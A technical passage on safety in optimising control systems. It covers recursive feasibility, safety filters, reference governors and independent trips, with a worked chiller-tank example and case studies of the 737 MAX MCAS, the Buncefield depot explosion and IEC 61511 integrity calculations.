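This controller lacks recursive feasibility, which means that if the problem has a solution now and the controller applies the first action of that solution, there will be another solution at the next step. Designers usually ensure this with a terminal set, a set of states in which every plan must end. They choose the set so that some simple, known action can keep the plant inside it without breaking any limit.

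The proof is that, at the next step, the controller can drop the action it has just taken, keep the rest of the old plan and add the known action at the end. This new plan satisfies every limit, so a solution exists, and the solver can look for a better one. In the example, the plan made at 10:00 would have to end at 16:00 with the 2 MWh needed for the two remaining hot hours, so charging would start at 10:00, just in time.

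A longer window can replace end conditions. With eight hours, the 10:00 plan already includes the whole hot period. *Robust Economic Model Predictive Control without Terminal Conditions* (Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) notes that designers often leave out end conditions, which are hard to design, add computation and reduce the range of starting states from which the controller works. The paper proves that a solution continues to exist without them if the window is long enough. The proof requires, among other things, that the plant has a best steady operating point and can reach it quickly from any permitted start.

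### Choosing how a plan ends

Some end conditions also stop a controller from running its stores down. The strictest kind requires the last predicted state to equal one chosen steady state, which the plant can hold with a constant action. Fagiano and Teel (2012), in *On generalized terminal state constraints for model predictive control*, describe this condition as quite restrictive, so it typically needs long windows. They instead let the plan end at any steady state, as long as the cost of holding it is no higher than the cost of holding the previous plan's end point. The problem then has a solution from more starting states, and in their examples much shorter windows performed about as well.

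For the tank, that extra freedom removes the protection. A tank that loses nothing can stay at any level while the chiller matches the load, so every level is a steady state. Holding an empty tank costs no more than holding a full one, so a plan can end with the tank empty, just as it could with no condition.

*A new formulation of Economic Model Predictive Control without terminal constraint* (Alamir and Pannocchia, 2020) replaces the terminal constraint with a penalty on changes of state, weighted more heavily at the last step. The paper includes a proof that the plant settles near its best steady state, even with a fairly short prediction window. The method suits a process that runs best at constant conditions, but not a tank that saves money only by filling and emptying, because the penalty discourages those changes and a tank that stayed empty would incur no penalty.

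Another option is a terminal cost, which prices the state at the end of the window to account for what happens afterwards. For the tank, the correct price is that of night power, £40 per MWh. This is well below the £120 saved by day, so the plan still drains the tank. A reserve against chiller failures therefore needs a separate limit.

*Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* also uses its two-battery example, in which a one-day window left the large battery almost unused, to test a remedy that needs no steady state. The designer writes a simple rule that charges the large battery at a fixed rate when power is cheaper than a threshold and otherwise discharges it to meet demand. Each plan must end near a point calculated from that rule, with a penalty for distance from the point. To find the next end point, the controller applies one step of the rule to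 the final state of its latest plan. The old plan extended by that step is always permitted, which gives recursive feasibility.

Over 24 simulated days, the controller with a free end cost 54.6% more than the best possible plan, the rule alone cost 39.6% more, and the combination cost 5.4% more. These results come from a single simulation with constant demand, and the threshold indirectly gives the controller information about prices beyond its window. If prices rose above the threshold permanently, the rule would never charge the large battery, and the end points would no longer be a useful guide.

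Re-planning creates a further problem for fixed end conditions because the end of the window moves. Suppose every 24-hour plan must end with 4 MWh in the tank and the chiller can draw 3 MW. A plan made at 22:00 has that reserve in place at 22:00 the next day. But a plan made at midnight can empty the tank by 22:00 and put 4 MWh back in the last two hours, when electricity is cheap. A controller that re-plans every hour can therefore meet the end condition in every plan and still reach 22:00 with nothing stored. To protect the evening reserve, the engineer has to apply the limit at 22:00, wherever that hour falls in the window.

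### Margins for a model that is wrong

The proof of recursive feasibility assumes that the plant does exactly what the model predicts. To allow for errors, Schwenkel and colleagues use an established method called a tube. The controller plans for an idealised plant without disturbances, and a correction rule steers the real plant back towards that plan. If the disturbances have a known bound, the real state stays within a fixed distance of the planned one. The controller can then keep the real plant within its limits by using tighter limits in the plan.

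In the chiller plant, suppose the load forecast can be wrong by up to 0.1 MW in any hour and the chiller makes up the difference in the next. The energy stored in the tank then stays within 0.1 MWh of the plan, so planning to keep 4.1 MWh guarantees a reserve of 4 MWh, at an extra cost of £8 a day. Without the hourly correction, the errors could add up to 2.4 MWh over a day.

The correction also needs spare power, so the plan can use only 1.9 MW of the chiller's 2 MW cap. This raises the bill only when the tank starts the night nearly empty. *Learning Soft Constrained MPC Value Functions* (2024) combines margins with slack by putting the penalty on the tightened limit, so the penalty begins to rise before the plant reaches the real limit.

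These guarantees hold only for errors within the assumed bound. A margin designed for an error of 0.1 MW can fail if the forecast is out by 0.3 MW on the hottest day of the year, when the building most needs the margin.

### When each action is within its limit but the total is not

Limiting each action does not always limit the total, and the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case. Its flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushes the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is too high. It does this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. MCAS follows fixed rules and is not an optimiser, but an optimiser's limits can fail in the same way.

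In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, according to the House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near stalls at low speed, Boeing raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees and allowed MCAS to activate at lower speeds.

The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation separately. A review of the aircraft by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains how activations could add up. Each one moved the stabiliser by a set increment, whatever the stabiliser's position. If a pilot countered with the electric trim switch, even briefly, releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor reading was still high, MCAS commanded nose-down again five seconds later. If a pilot reversed 1 degree after each full command, the stabiliser would be 4.5 degrees further nose-down after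 three rounds, although every command had stayed within the limit. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after a faulty reading from a single sensor led to repeated activations.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) records that Boeing considered repeated erroneous activations and concluded that several were no worse than one. Boeing assumed that the crew would restore the trim after each activation, and that assumption was the only limit on the total trim change. The review panel, to which the FAA invited nine other aviation authorities, also found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after the revision that preceded the low-speed change. Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case and did not update the analysis.

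An earlier version of MCAS, on the Air Force's KC-46 tanker, could move the stabiliser only once per activation. Boeing's corrected software for the 737 MAX permits one activation for each period of high angle of attack. Pilots can interrupt it, but the total nose-down movement cannot exceed that of a single command. A second limit stops MCAS if the stabiliser passes a position that would leave the pilots too little control through the column. In optimiser terms, the first limit applies to a total and the second to a state. The corrected software also compares two sensors, because neither limit would prevent a false activation.

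The table's limit on compressor starts has the same weakness if it covers only the current plan. A controller that re-plans every hour begins each plan with a fresh allowance of three starts. It could start the compressor every second hour, twelve times a day, without any plan exceeding the limit. The model therefore has to count the starts already made and apply the limit to every rolling 24-hour period. The plant should also store that count where a software restart or an operator's reset cannot clear it.

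### Signs of a badly set limit

If the solver often fails to find a feasible plan, some limits conflict or the plant is already outside one of them. An engineer can identify the limits involved by softening all the state limits and checking which slack variables stay above zero. Occasional failures are normal after faults, but frequent failures during ordinary operation suggest a mistake in the limits or the model.

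Slack that appears every day means that the optimiser routinely trades violations of a soft limit against its other objectives. With an exact penalty, slack should be zero except when the plant cannot keep the limit, so raising the penalty weight is a useful test. If the slack disappears, the old weight was too low. If it remains, no plan can meet the limit, and someone has to change the limit or the plant. The test is less clear with squared penalties, because some slack nearly always remains.

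A limit that is always active may be correct, as in Skogestad's oil and gas example, where the most profitable operation lies at a limit. The tank reaches its 8 MWh capacity every morning for the same reason. A chiller that runs at its 2 MW cap all night, every night, is more worrying, because it has no spare capacity to make up for an hour lost to a fault. If the optimiser plans for a measured reserve of exactly 4 MWh at 22:00 every evening, the limit has no margin, and any forecast error in the wrong direction will violate it.

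## Checking and correcting each command before it reaches the plant

Limits inside an optimiser protect the plant only if the model, solver and settings are right. Engineers cannot always add such limits, because a trained network outputs a command without solving for a plan, and a supplier may not let customers see its controller's code. In such cases they can put a safety filter between the controller and the plant to check each proposed command and either pass it on or change it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on the physical world, notes that a filter does this even when no alarm has sounded, unlike a scheme that switches to a backup controller after a fault.

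Filtering commands is attractive mainly because a proof about the filter can hold for any controller behind it. *OpenRing* (2026) describes a guard for factory floors where driverless vehicles share one-way lanes. Vehicles jam when a ring of lane segments fills up and each queue waits for the one ahead. The guard checks a planner's proposed routes and vetoes any that would complete such a ring. The paper's central theorem is that a floor in a safe state stays safe after every event, and the proof assumes nothing about the planner. A planner that proposes the worst possible routes lowers throughput but cannot jam the floor. A second theorem shows that any workable rule acting only on proposals would have to make the same vetoes.

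### Commands that make a later breach unavoidable

Comparing each command with the limits is not enough. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem in safety-critical control is that an action can appear to break no constraint and still lead to a state where failure is unavoidable.

In the chiller illustration, suppose the tank has a floor of 2 MWh, below which its water is too warm for a server room. On the hot day described earlier, the load rises from 1 to 3 MW at 14:00 for four hours, and the chiller can supply only 2 MW. At 13:00 the tank holds 6 MWh, and an optimiser with a short planning horizon outputs a command to turn the chiller off for an hour. That would leave 5 MWh at 14:00, well above the floor. But even with the chiller at full power from then on, the tank would lose 1 MWh an hour, reaching the floor at 17:00 and falling below it in the next hour.

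The safe set consists of the states from which some series of permitted commands can keep the plant within every limit from then on. At 14:00 on this day, its lower bound is 6 MWh, although the limit itself is 2 MWh. At 13:00 the lower bound is 5 MWh, because the chiller can still add 1 MWh before the heat arrives. A safety filter must keep the plant inside this smaller set, or inside a part of it that is easier to calculate.

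### Calculating the whole safe set

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the largest possible safe set. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, give the discrete-time form. Let $m(x)$ be the margin to the nearest limit in state $x$, negative if the plant has already broken one. The safety value $V$ then satisfies

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{m(x),\;\max_{u}V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the next state after command $u$. In words, $V$ is the smallest margin the plant will ever have if it uses the best commands from now on. The safe set contains every state where $V$ is zero or more. For the tank at 14:00, $V$ is $-1$ with 5 MWh stored and 0 with 6 MWh.

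The simplest filter built on $V$ leaves every command unchanged while $V$ is positive. When $V$ reaches zero, the filter overrides the controller and applies the command with the best safety value. This gives the controller as much freedom as possible, but the filter intervenes late and abruptly.

Computation limits the method because a program usually solves the equation on a grid of states, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, six variables need a trillion points. Even the best grid methods can usually handle at most six continuous variables, according to Oh and colleagues. The tank has one state variable, but a racing car has far more.

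### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids that calculation. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is positive inside a proposed safe set and zero at its edge, then limits how fast $h$ may fall. In van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, the filter solves

$$\min_{u\in\mathcal U}\;\|u-u^{\text{req}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

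Here $u^{\text{req}}$ is the requested command, $\mathcal U$ is the set of commands the actuators can carry out, and $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with $h$, so $h$ may fall quickly far from the edge but cannot fall at the edge. In many machines the rates of change depend linearly on the command, so the constraint is linear in $u$. Since the objective is quadratic, the problem is then a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

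For the tank, take $h$ as the level minus 2 MWh and use hourly steps. The discrete version requires

$$h_{k+1}\ge 0.75\,h_k$$

With 4 MWh in the tank, $h$ is 2, so the next value must be at least 1.5 and the level may fall only to 3.5 MWh. If the optimiser's command would draw the whole 1 MWh of cooling from the tank, the filter cuts the discharge to 0.5 MWh and the chiller must supply the rest. In general, with a 1 MW load, the filter raises the chiller's power to at least $1-0.25h$ megawatts. Over the next three hours, the permitted discharge falls to 0.38, 0.28 and 0.21 MWh, so the level approaches 2 MWh but never reaches it.

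A last-moment filter would have allowed 1 MWh in each of the first two hours and then none. The barrier intervenes earlier, so the chiller picks up the load gradually. But it also intervenes on ordinary days, when there is no danger because the chiller can easily hold the tank at 3 MWh. Oh and colleagues note that a barrier function generally protects a smaller set of states than reachability does.

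The difficult part is finding an $h$ for which some permitted command always satisfies the condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) identifies linear systems where this holds. When the safety limits and the actuator limits act along the same directions, the filter has an explicit formula and always remains feasible. Other plants need a separate feasibility check.

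### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter tests a command by looking for a way out afterwards. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, solve this problem at each step:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\|u_0-u^{\text{req}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in\mathcal X,\;\; u_i\in\mathcal U,\;\; x_N\in\mathcal S_f$$

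The sets $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal U$ contain the permitted states and commands, and every path must end in the terminal set $\mathcal S_f$. The problem resembles model predictive control, but the objective measures only how far the first command differs from the requested one. If a permitted path to $\mathcal S_f$ begins with the requested command, the filter passes that command on unchanged. Otherwise it applies the closest command that begins such a path. The rest of the path is a backup that the filter recalculates at the next step. The terminal set ensures that a path will exist then, by the same recursive-feasibility argument as for the optimiser.

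On the hot day, the tank holds 6 MWh at 13:00 and must still hold at least 6 MWh at 14:00 to stay above the floor afterwards. The filter therefore changes the command from "chiller off" to 1 MW. With 6.5 MWh stored, it would set only 0.5 MW. On an ordinary day, with 4 MWh stored, it would allow the full 1 MWh discharge that the barrier cut in half. The filter intervenes less than the barrier because it does more calculation, but it also needs a load forecast to 18:00.

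### Reference governors

A reference governor filters the set-points that an optimiser sends to the regulatory loops. If the last set-point was $r_{k-1}$ and the optimiser now requests $r^{\text{req}}$, the governor sends

$$r_k=r_{k-1}+\kappa\,(r^{\text{req}}-r_{k-1}),\qquad 0\le\kappa\le1$$

It chooses the largest $\kappa$ for which the loop would stay within every limit if the set-point remained at $r_k$ from then on. Setting $\kappa$ to zero repeats the previous set-point, which has already passed this test, so a fallback exists as long as the model and the assumed disturbances are right.

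Suppose the chilled water is steady at 12 °C, the optimiser requests 6 °C and the chiller cuts out at 5 °C. If the temperature loop overshoots by a quarter of any step, going straight to 6 °C would take the water down to 4.5 °C. The governor sends 6.4 °C instead, so the water falls only to 5 °C. The governor can send 6 °C once the loop has settled. It needs little computation and leaves the existing loops in place, but it depends on those loops being stable and cannot make an actuator work harder than the loop would.

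### Backup manoeuvres designed in advance

Another family of filters uses a backup manoeuvre designed in advance, such as braking to a stop or moving to an empty lane. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. All three use a nominal policy (the ordinary controller) and a backup policy that brings the machine to a terminal set of states and keeps it there.

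Model predictive shielding simulates the nominal policy for one update interval, followed by the backup manoeuvre. It passes the nominal command if that path is safe and otherwise switches to the backup. A filter called gatekeeper repeats this simulation for many switching times and looks for the longest period of nominal control that still ends in a safe backup. A backup control barrier function defines a safe set from simulated backup paths, and a quadratic program then chooses a command that keeps the machine inside it. This command usually differs from both the nominal and backup commands.

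Kim and colleagues' main criticism is that backup-based filters are myopic because they evaluate the nominal policy through the backup manoeuvre and don't check whether the nominal policy would itself remain safe. Their example is a simulated robot in a hallway with a side pocket where it can hide. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passes through at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. The backup manoeuvre is to return to the pocket. Shortly after the robot leaves, turning back may be unsafe, although continuing to the goal would be safe. Shielding and the backup barrier sent the robot back each time, so it never reached the goal. Gatekeeper let the robot go once the obstacle had passed.

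| Filter | Nominal control kept, hallway | Reached the goal | Computing time, hallway | Nominal control kept, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms | 60.8% |
| Predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms | 100% |

The highway test used a more realistic car model with eight state variables. The car's own lane was clear, but the lane change that served as the backup passed near another vehicle, so two of the filters changed lanes unnecessarily. Running gatekeeper's simulations in parallel cut its computation time in the hallway test to 1.30 ms.

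Gatekeeper provably leaves the nominal command unchanged wherever shielding does, because shielding tests one of the switching times that gatekeeper searches. The percentages are weaker evidence, since each is an average of five simulated trials and one of the paper's authors, Dimitra Panagou, helped develop gatekeeper. Gatekeeper must predict the nominal policy for several seconds, which is easier for a fixed control law than for a human driver. If its search period is too short, it behaves much like shielding.

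The backup barrier takes more computing because it requires calculating how a small change in the current state would alter the whole backup path. According to van Wijk and colleagues, this means solving $n+n^2$ differential equations for $n$ state variables, or 72 for the eight-state car. They propose mixing the nominal command with the smallest share of the backup command that keeps the system safe, which requires fewer equations and has an explicit solution.

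The five approaches need different things:

| Method | What engineers must supply | Work at run time | Actuator strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | A full model with few states | Little, after a very large calculation in advance | Counted exactly |
| Barrier function | A valid $h$ and a model of how commands change it | One small quadratic program | Enough to satisfy the condition everywhere in the set |
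| Predictive filter | A model, forecasts and a terminal set | A whole trajectory at each step | Enough to complete some backup path |
| Reference governor | Stable loops and a model of their response | A search over one number | No more than the loops already use |
| Backup-based filter | A model and a tested manoeuvre | One or many simulations | Enough to complete that manoeuvre |

A predictive filter with hourly steps is practical to compute for the chiller plant and makes full use of the tank. A robot that needs a new command every few milliseconds may only have time to check a barrier or simulate a single manoeuvre.

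### Two racing experiments

Racing is a hard test because a good driver is always close to the limit. Tearle and colleagues tested their predictive filter on a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car on a track 80 cm wide. Cameras measured the car's position, and the filter solved its optimisation problem 80 times a second over the next 60 steps, or three-quarters of a second. The terminal set contained states close to the centre line, from which a simple controller could keep following the track.

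In one run, a person drove with a joystick and deliberately failed to turn at corners or swerved towards the wall. The filter barely changed the sensible commands, corrected the dangerous ones and kept the car on the track for the whole lap. In another, a neural network learned by copying a model predictive controller while it drove the car. At first it tried to cut corners, so the filter intervened often. After a few rounds of training, the filter made almost no major interventions.

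The experiment showed that such a filter can run fast enough on a real, highly dynamic machine, but the formal guarantee did not fully apply. Tearle and colleagues made the track limits and the terminal set soft constraints so that the solver always had an answer. Their proof for the terminal set covers stretches of constant curvature, not the points where one curve meets the next. They report individual laps but give no failure rates or comparison with unfiltered driving.

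In a larger trial by Oh and colleagues, 83 people drove a simulated racing car at Silverstone. The trial compared two filters that used the same learned safety value. The "last-resort" filter did nothing until the value reached zero and then took over completely. The "human-centred" filter chose the command closest to the driver's that would keep the value after the command to at least a fixed fraction of its current level. This is the same kind of rule as the one for the tank, with the learned value in place of $h$.

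A program learned the safety value by trial and error in the simulator over more than three weeks, using 133 measurements of the car and its surroundings but no equations for the car. Each person drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with their group's filter (or no filter, in the unassisted group), then five more without help. Each filter group had 29 people and the unassisted group had 25. Average experience was similar across the groups.

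With the human-centred filter, failures were close to zero and significantly rarer than without help. The reduction came from drivers leaving the track less often, since collisions did not fall significantly. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety. The human-centred filter was active more of the time than the last-resort one (30.3% against 19.7%), but it changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305). Drivers also reported more control and a smoother ride with the human-centred filter. How often a filter intervenes is therefore a poor measure of how intrusive it is.

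Oh and colleagues do not prove that the learned safety value is correct, so the near-zero failure rate is only an empirical result for one car on one track. Lap times did not improve significantly. The researchers also warn that drivers may come to rely too much on the filter.

### How filters fail

A filter can solve its own problem perfectly and still let the plant break a limit if its model of the plant is wrong. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, simulated a two-jointed robot arm with a filter whose model had the motor currents responding instantly. The arm stayed within its limits when the motors were fast but broke them when the motors were slower, even though the filter's condition included a safety margin. They prove that the guarantee carries over to the full machine if the neglected part is fast enough, but for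 a smaller set of starting states. The same theory covers a filter that sends out its solver's latest estimate before the calculation has finished. In the chiller plant, if the filter's model has the chiller starting at once when it really takes 15 minutes, the tank has to supply an extra 0.25 MWh. That would take the tank below its floor if the level was already less than 0.25 MWh above it.

*Physical AI* also lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among a filter's requirements. If the level sensor reads 1 MWh too high, the tank rule starts from 4 MWh when the tank holds 3. An optimiser that discharges as much as the rule allows will bring the reading down to 2.84 MWh after three hours. The filter allows this, but the true level is then 1.84 MWh. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 0.2 MWh, they can set the filter's floor at 2.2 MWh. They also need a second measurement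 to detect a sensor that has failed outright.

A weak actuator can leave the filter with no solution even when the plant would stay within its limits. On the hot day, even a full tank falls to 5 MWh by 17:00 with the chiller at its 2 MW cap. The barrier rule then requires 2.25 MW, so the filter has no solution, although the tank would still hold 4 MWh at the end of the hot period, twice the floor. Lowering the factor from 0.75 to 0.5 solves this. If the tank holds only 5 MWh at 14:00, no factor will help, and the plant needs more chiller power or less load.

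*Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (2026) found the same kind of failure in a backup-based filter for a simple moving mass. With ordinary parameter choices, the filter had no solution at some points inside its safe set. Letting the controller adjust the rate of approach as it ran fixed the problem.

When a filter returns no command, it needs a fallback that engineers have chosen in advance. Engineers also need to know whether the limits were impossible to meet or the solver failed. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that the two are hard to tell apart when the solver stops on numerical convergence. Its example is an aircraft filter that must correct the flight path while the control surfaces are near their own limits. For a single safety limit with simple actuator bounds, its method tests directly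 whether a solution exists and, if so, finds it in a finite number of steps.

Limits that are reasonable individually can also conflict. If a feeder fault limits the chiller to 0.3 MW while the tank rule at 4 MWh requires 0.5 MW, no command satisfies both. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) presents a test for such conflicts in groups of robots that must avoid one another. The test identifies the few interactions that cause a conflict and shows whether retuning the filter, adding actuator power or dividing the avoidance work differently would remove it. In some states, extra power cannot help. For the chiller, someone has to decide beforehand whether the feeder limit or the tank rule takes priority.

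A filter can enforce every limit and still stop the machine from doing its job, as with the robot that kept returning to its pocket. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) shows that filters with several limits can create new resting points on the edge of the safe set, where the machine stays instead of reaching its target. These filters can also let some variables grow without bound along a direction that no limit covers. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds a constraint to deal with this. The filter calculates a penalty for the distance from the target along the backup path and requires that penalty to fall at each step. The machine then converges on the target, but the controller has less freedom.

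### When the optimiser always presses on the filter

Filter designers usually expect interventions to be occasional, but an optimiser whose model lacks the limit will push against it whenever that improves its objective. Van Wijk and colleagues simulate the extreme case, a controller that always pushes a moving mass towards a forbidden region. An earlier method that blended the nominal and backup commands according to the distance from the region's edge made the mass oscillate at the edge, but the backup barrier and their own method did not. Commands can also flicker between the requested and the safe value at a boundary, so Tearle and colleagues add a small penalty on changes of command.

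Suppose the tank is full at 06:00 on an ordinary day and the optimiser, which has no floor in its model, always discharges as early as it can. The filter passes the commands for the first three hours unchanged and alters the command in each of the other 13 hours before 22:00. At 06:00 the optimiser predicted a daytime bill of £960, but the actual bill is about £1,209. Most of the difference is the £240 that keeping 2 MWh in the tank would cost in any case. But the optimiser's forecasts are still wrong every day, and the filter sets the chiller's power for most of the daytime, so any error in the filter's model or sensor affects the plant daily.

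The remedy is to put the filter's rule into the optimiser as well, with a slightly higher floor. The optimiser then plans within the limit, and the filter acts mainly when the load, the plant or the software departs from the plan. The two copies should not share a sensor or model file, because a single mistake would then defeat both.

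## Independent trips, watchdogs and emergency stops

A trip is even more separate from the optimiser, sharing no sensor, logic or shutdown equipment with it. In the chiller example, a safety filter might run on the optimiser's computer, read the same thermometer and act through the same chiller controls. A trip would use a second thermometer on the chilled-water pipe and a relay that cuts the compressor's power at 3 °C.

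If the trip and the optimiser share a thermometer that reads high, both will treat freezing water as warm. If they share a computer, one crash stops both. If they share the heavy switch in the compressor's power supply, neither can stop the compressor once the switch's contacts have welded shut. The optimiser also must not be able to change the trip's setting.

### The overfilled tank at Buncefield

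The Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, had a separate device of this kind, but it did not work on the night of 10 December 2005. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), a report by the regulators who investigated the accident, gives the sequence of events. Petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at 18:50. A gauge displayed the level in the control room, and three alarms set at different levels relied on its reading. At 03:05 the next morning, the gauge stuck at a reading below all three alarm levels, so none could sound as the tank kept filling.

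An independent switch above those levels should have closed the pipeline valves automatically, but it failed too. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded shortly after 06:00. The accident injured more than 40 people and the fire lasted five days, but nobody died.

The three alarms amounted to one layer of protection because they all relied on the same gauge, and none sounded when it stuck. The switch was a second layer, but it was disabled. Its test lever turned off the protection when in the lower position, and a padlock was meant to keep it out of that position. The maintenance contractor's staff thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, so they never fitted it. After routine tests they left the lever in the lower position or free to fall into it.

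Comparing the expected and measured levels could have revealed the stuck gauge. According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm based on this comparison. A paper on the website of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a similar function as already installed, but apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912 that weekend. In either case, somebody would still have had to respond to the alarm. The Competent Authority concluded that overfill protection should be independent of normal monitoring and should not depend on operators responding to alarms.

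### Working out how good a trip has to be

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic protection in the process industries, calls each such protection a safety instrumented function. Each function consists of the sensor, logic and final element (usually a valve or power switch) that together prevent one specified hazard. A building chiller would rarely come under this standard, but suppose this one uses ammonia, so that freezing water could burst a tube and release toxic gas.

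The engineer begins with the demand, which is an occasion when the trip has to act. Suppose pump failures and bad set-points would drive the water towards freezing once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. The next step is to credit whatever else stands between that event and an injury. The chiller's own cut-out at 5 °C stops the compressor nine times out of ten, and somebody is in the plant room a tenth of the time. Without the trip, the yearly frequency of injury is

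$$0.2\times0.1\times0.1=0.002$$

or once in 500 years. If the owner will accept once in 50,000 years, the trip has to reduce the risk by a factor of 100, so it may fail on at most one demand in 100.

Engineers call this calculation a layer of protection analysis. It is valid only if the layers are independent of one another and of the event that starts the sequence. If the cut-out uses the same thermometer as the temperature loop, and that thermometer causes the problem, the cut-out does not count and the trip has to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. IEC 61511 also limits the risk reduction that can be claimed for a protection layer in the ordinary control system to a factor of ten, however reliable its supplier believes it is.

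An optimiser can change the demand rate, the first number in the calculation. If colder water lowers the cost, the optimiser will hold the plant close to the cut-out, where a smaller disturbance is enough to reach it. If demands then come once a year instead of once in five, the trip has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500, and it is no longer good enough even though nobody has altered it. The optimiser's own limit should therefore lie well inside the trip setting, and an engineer who changes the objective should recalculate the demand rate.

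People can have the same effect. At Buncefield, storage space was short, and supervisors sometimes let tanks fill past the highest gauge alarm. They routinely used the alarms, which were meant as protection, to control filling. The gauge on Tank 912 had also stuck 14 times in the 102 days before the explosion, or about 50 times a year. The earlier episodes did not end in an overflow. Risk analysts often assume that a control loop fails once in ten years, and an analysis based on that figure would have badly understated how much the site depended on the switch.

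### Integrity levels and testing

IEC 61511 groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that faces no more than one demand a year, the level depends on the average probability that the function fails when the plant needs it:

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
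| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

For more frequent demands, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. In both cases the level applies to the whole function, so a certificate for the sensor alone is not enough to establish it.

A trip can fail without any outward sign, because it has nothing to do on most days. Engineers find such hidden faults with a proof test, which makes the trip act and checks that it does. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of dangerous failures that nothing else would reveal, and let $T$ be the time between tests. If the trip works just after a test, the chance that it has failed $t$ hours later is about $\lambda t$. The average over the interval is

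$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}}\approx\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T\lambda t\,dt=\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If the thermometer, relay and power switch have a combined failure rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, a trip tested every year (8,760 hours) fails on about 0.0088 of demands, which is in level 2. With a test every three years, it fails on about 0.026 of demands, which is only level 1. The chiller's trip may fail on no more than 0.01 of demands, so this equipment meets the limit only with the yearly test.

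This formula assumes that the test finds every hidden fault. If the yearly test finds only 90% of them, perhaps because it operates the relay without cooling the thermometer, and the rest stay hidden for the trip's 15-year life, the average rises to about 0.021. Even with a perfect test, bypassing the trip for one day a year while the chiller runs adds 0.0027 to the original 0.0088, which pushes the result out of level 2.

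Such gaps were far larger at Buncefield. The Competent Authority found that staff knew by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank and did not replace the switch until 1 July. Twelve weeks without a working switch is an unavailability of about 0.23 for that year, 26 times the figure calculated for the chiller trip. Another busy petrol tank had no working switch for at least nine months.

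The formula also leaves out systematic failures, which are caused by mistakes in design, installation or maintenance rather than random wear. A trip set to the wrong temperature fails on every demand. The padlock case is worse because the test itself could disable the switch. More frequent testing would have improved the calculated probability while giving staff more chances to leave the lever in the wrong place. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from reaching the disabled position.

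### Second channels and common causes

If one channel is not reliable enough, the engineer can fit two and let either stop the plant. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both have failed after $t$ hours is about $(\lambda t)^2$, which averages $(\lambda T)^2/3$ over the test interval $T$. For the chiller that average is about 0.0001, nearly 90 times lower than with a single channel.

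In practice, some faults disable both channels at once. The same technician may calibrate both thermometers wrongly, or ice may block both sensing lines. A common way to allow for this is to assume that a fixed share of failures affects every channel. With a share of 10% and yearly tests, the results are:

| Arrangement | All failures independent | 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
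| Either of two can trip | 0.00010 | 0.00096 |
| Any of three can trip | 0.0000013 | 0.00088 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.00031 | 0.0011 |

Shared failures account for about nine-tenths of the two-channel figure, so adding a third channel of the same kind barely reduces it. Using a different type of sensor, or having a different team maintain it, may reduce it more. The 10% is a judgement, though, and the two-channel result falls within level 3 by only 4%, so an engineer should not rely on that margin.

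*Learning from Other People's Mistakes* (2007) describes two space accidents in which duplicate safeguards failed together. It comes from the Aerospace Corporation, which investigates faults on US national security space missions. On the Ariane 501 rocket, a leftover calculation produced an error that had no bearing on the flight. The avionics treated it as a hardware fault and switched to the backup controller, which immediately hit the same error and shut down. On NASA's WIRE telescope, separate "arm" and "fire" commands were supposed to prevent small explosive charges from going off early. One chip controlled both commands, and it started up with all its outputs on. The charges fired, the telescope's cover opened and the coolant escaped.

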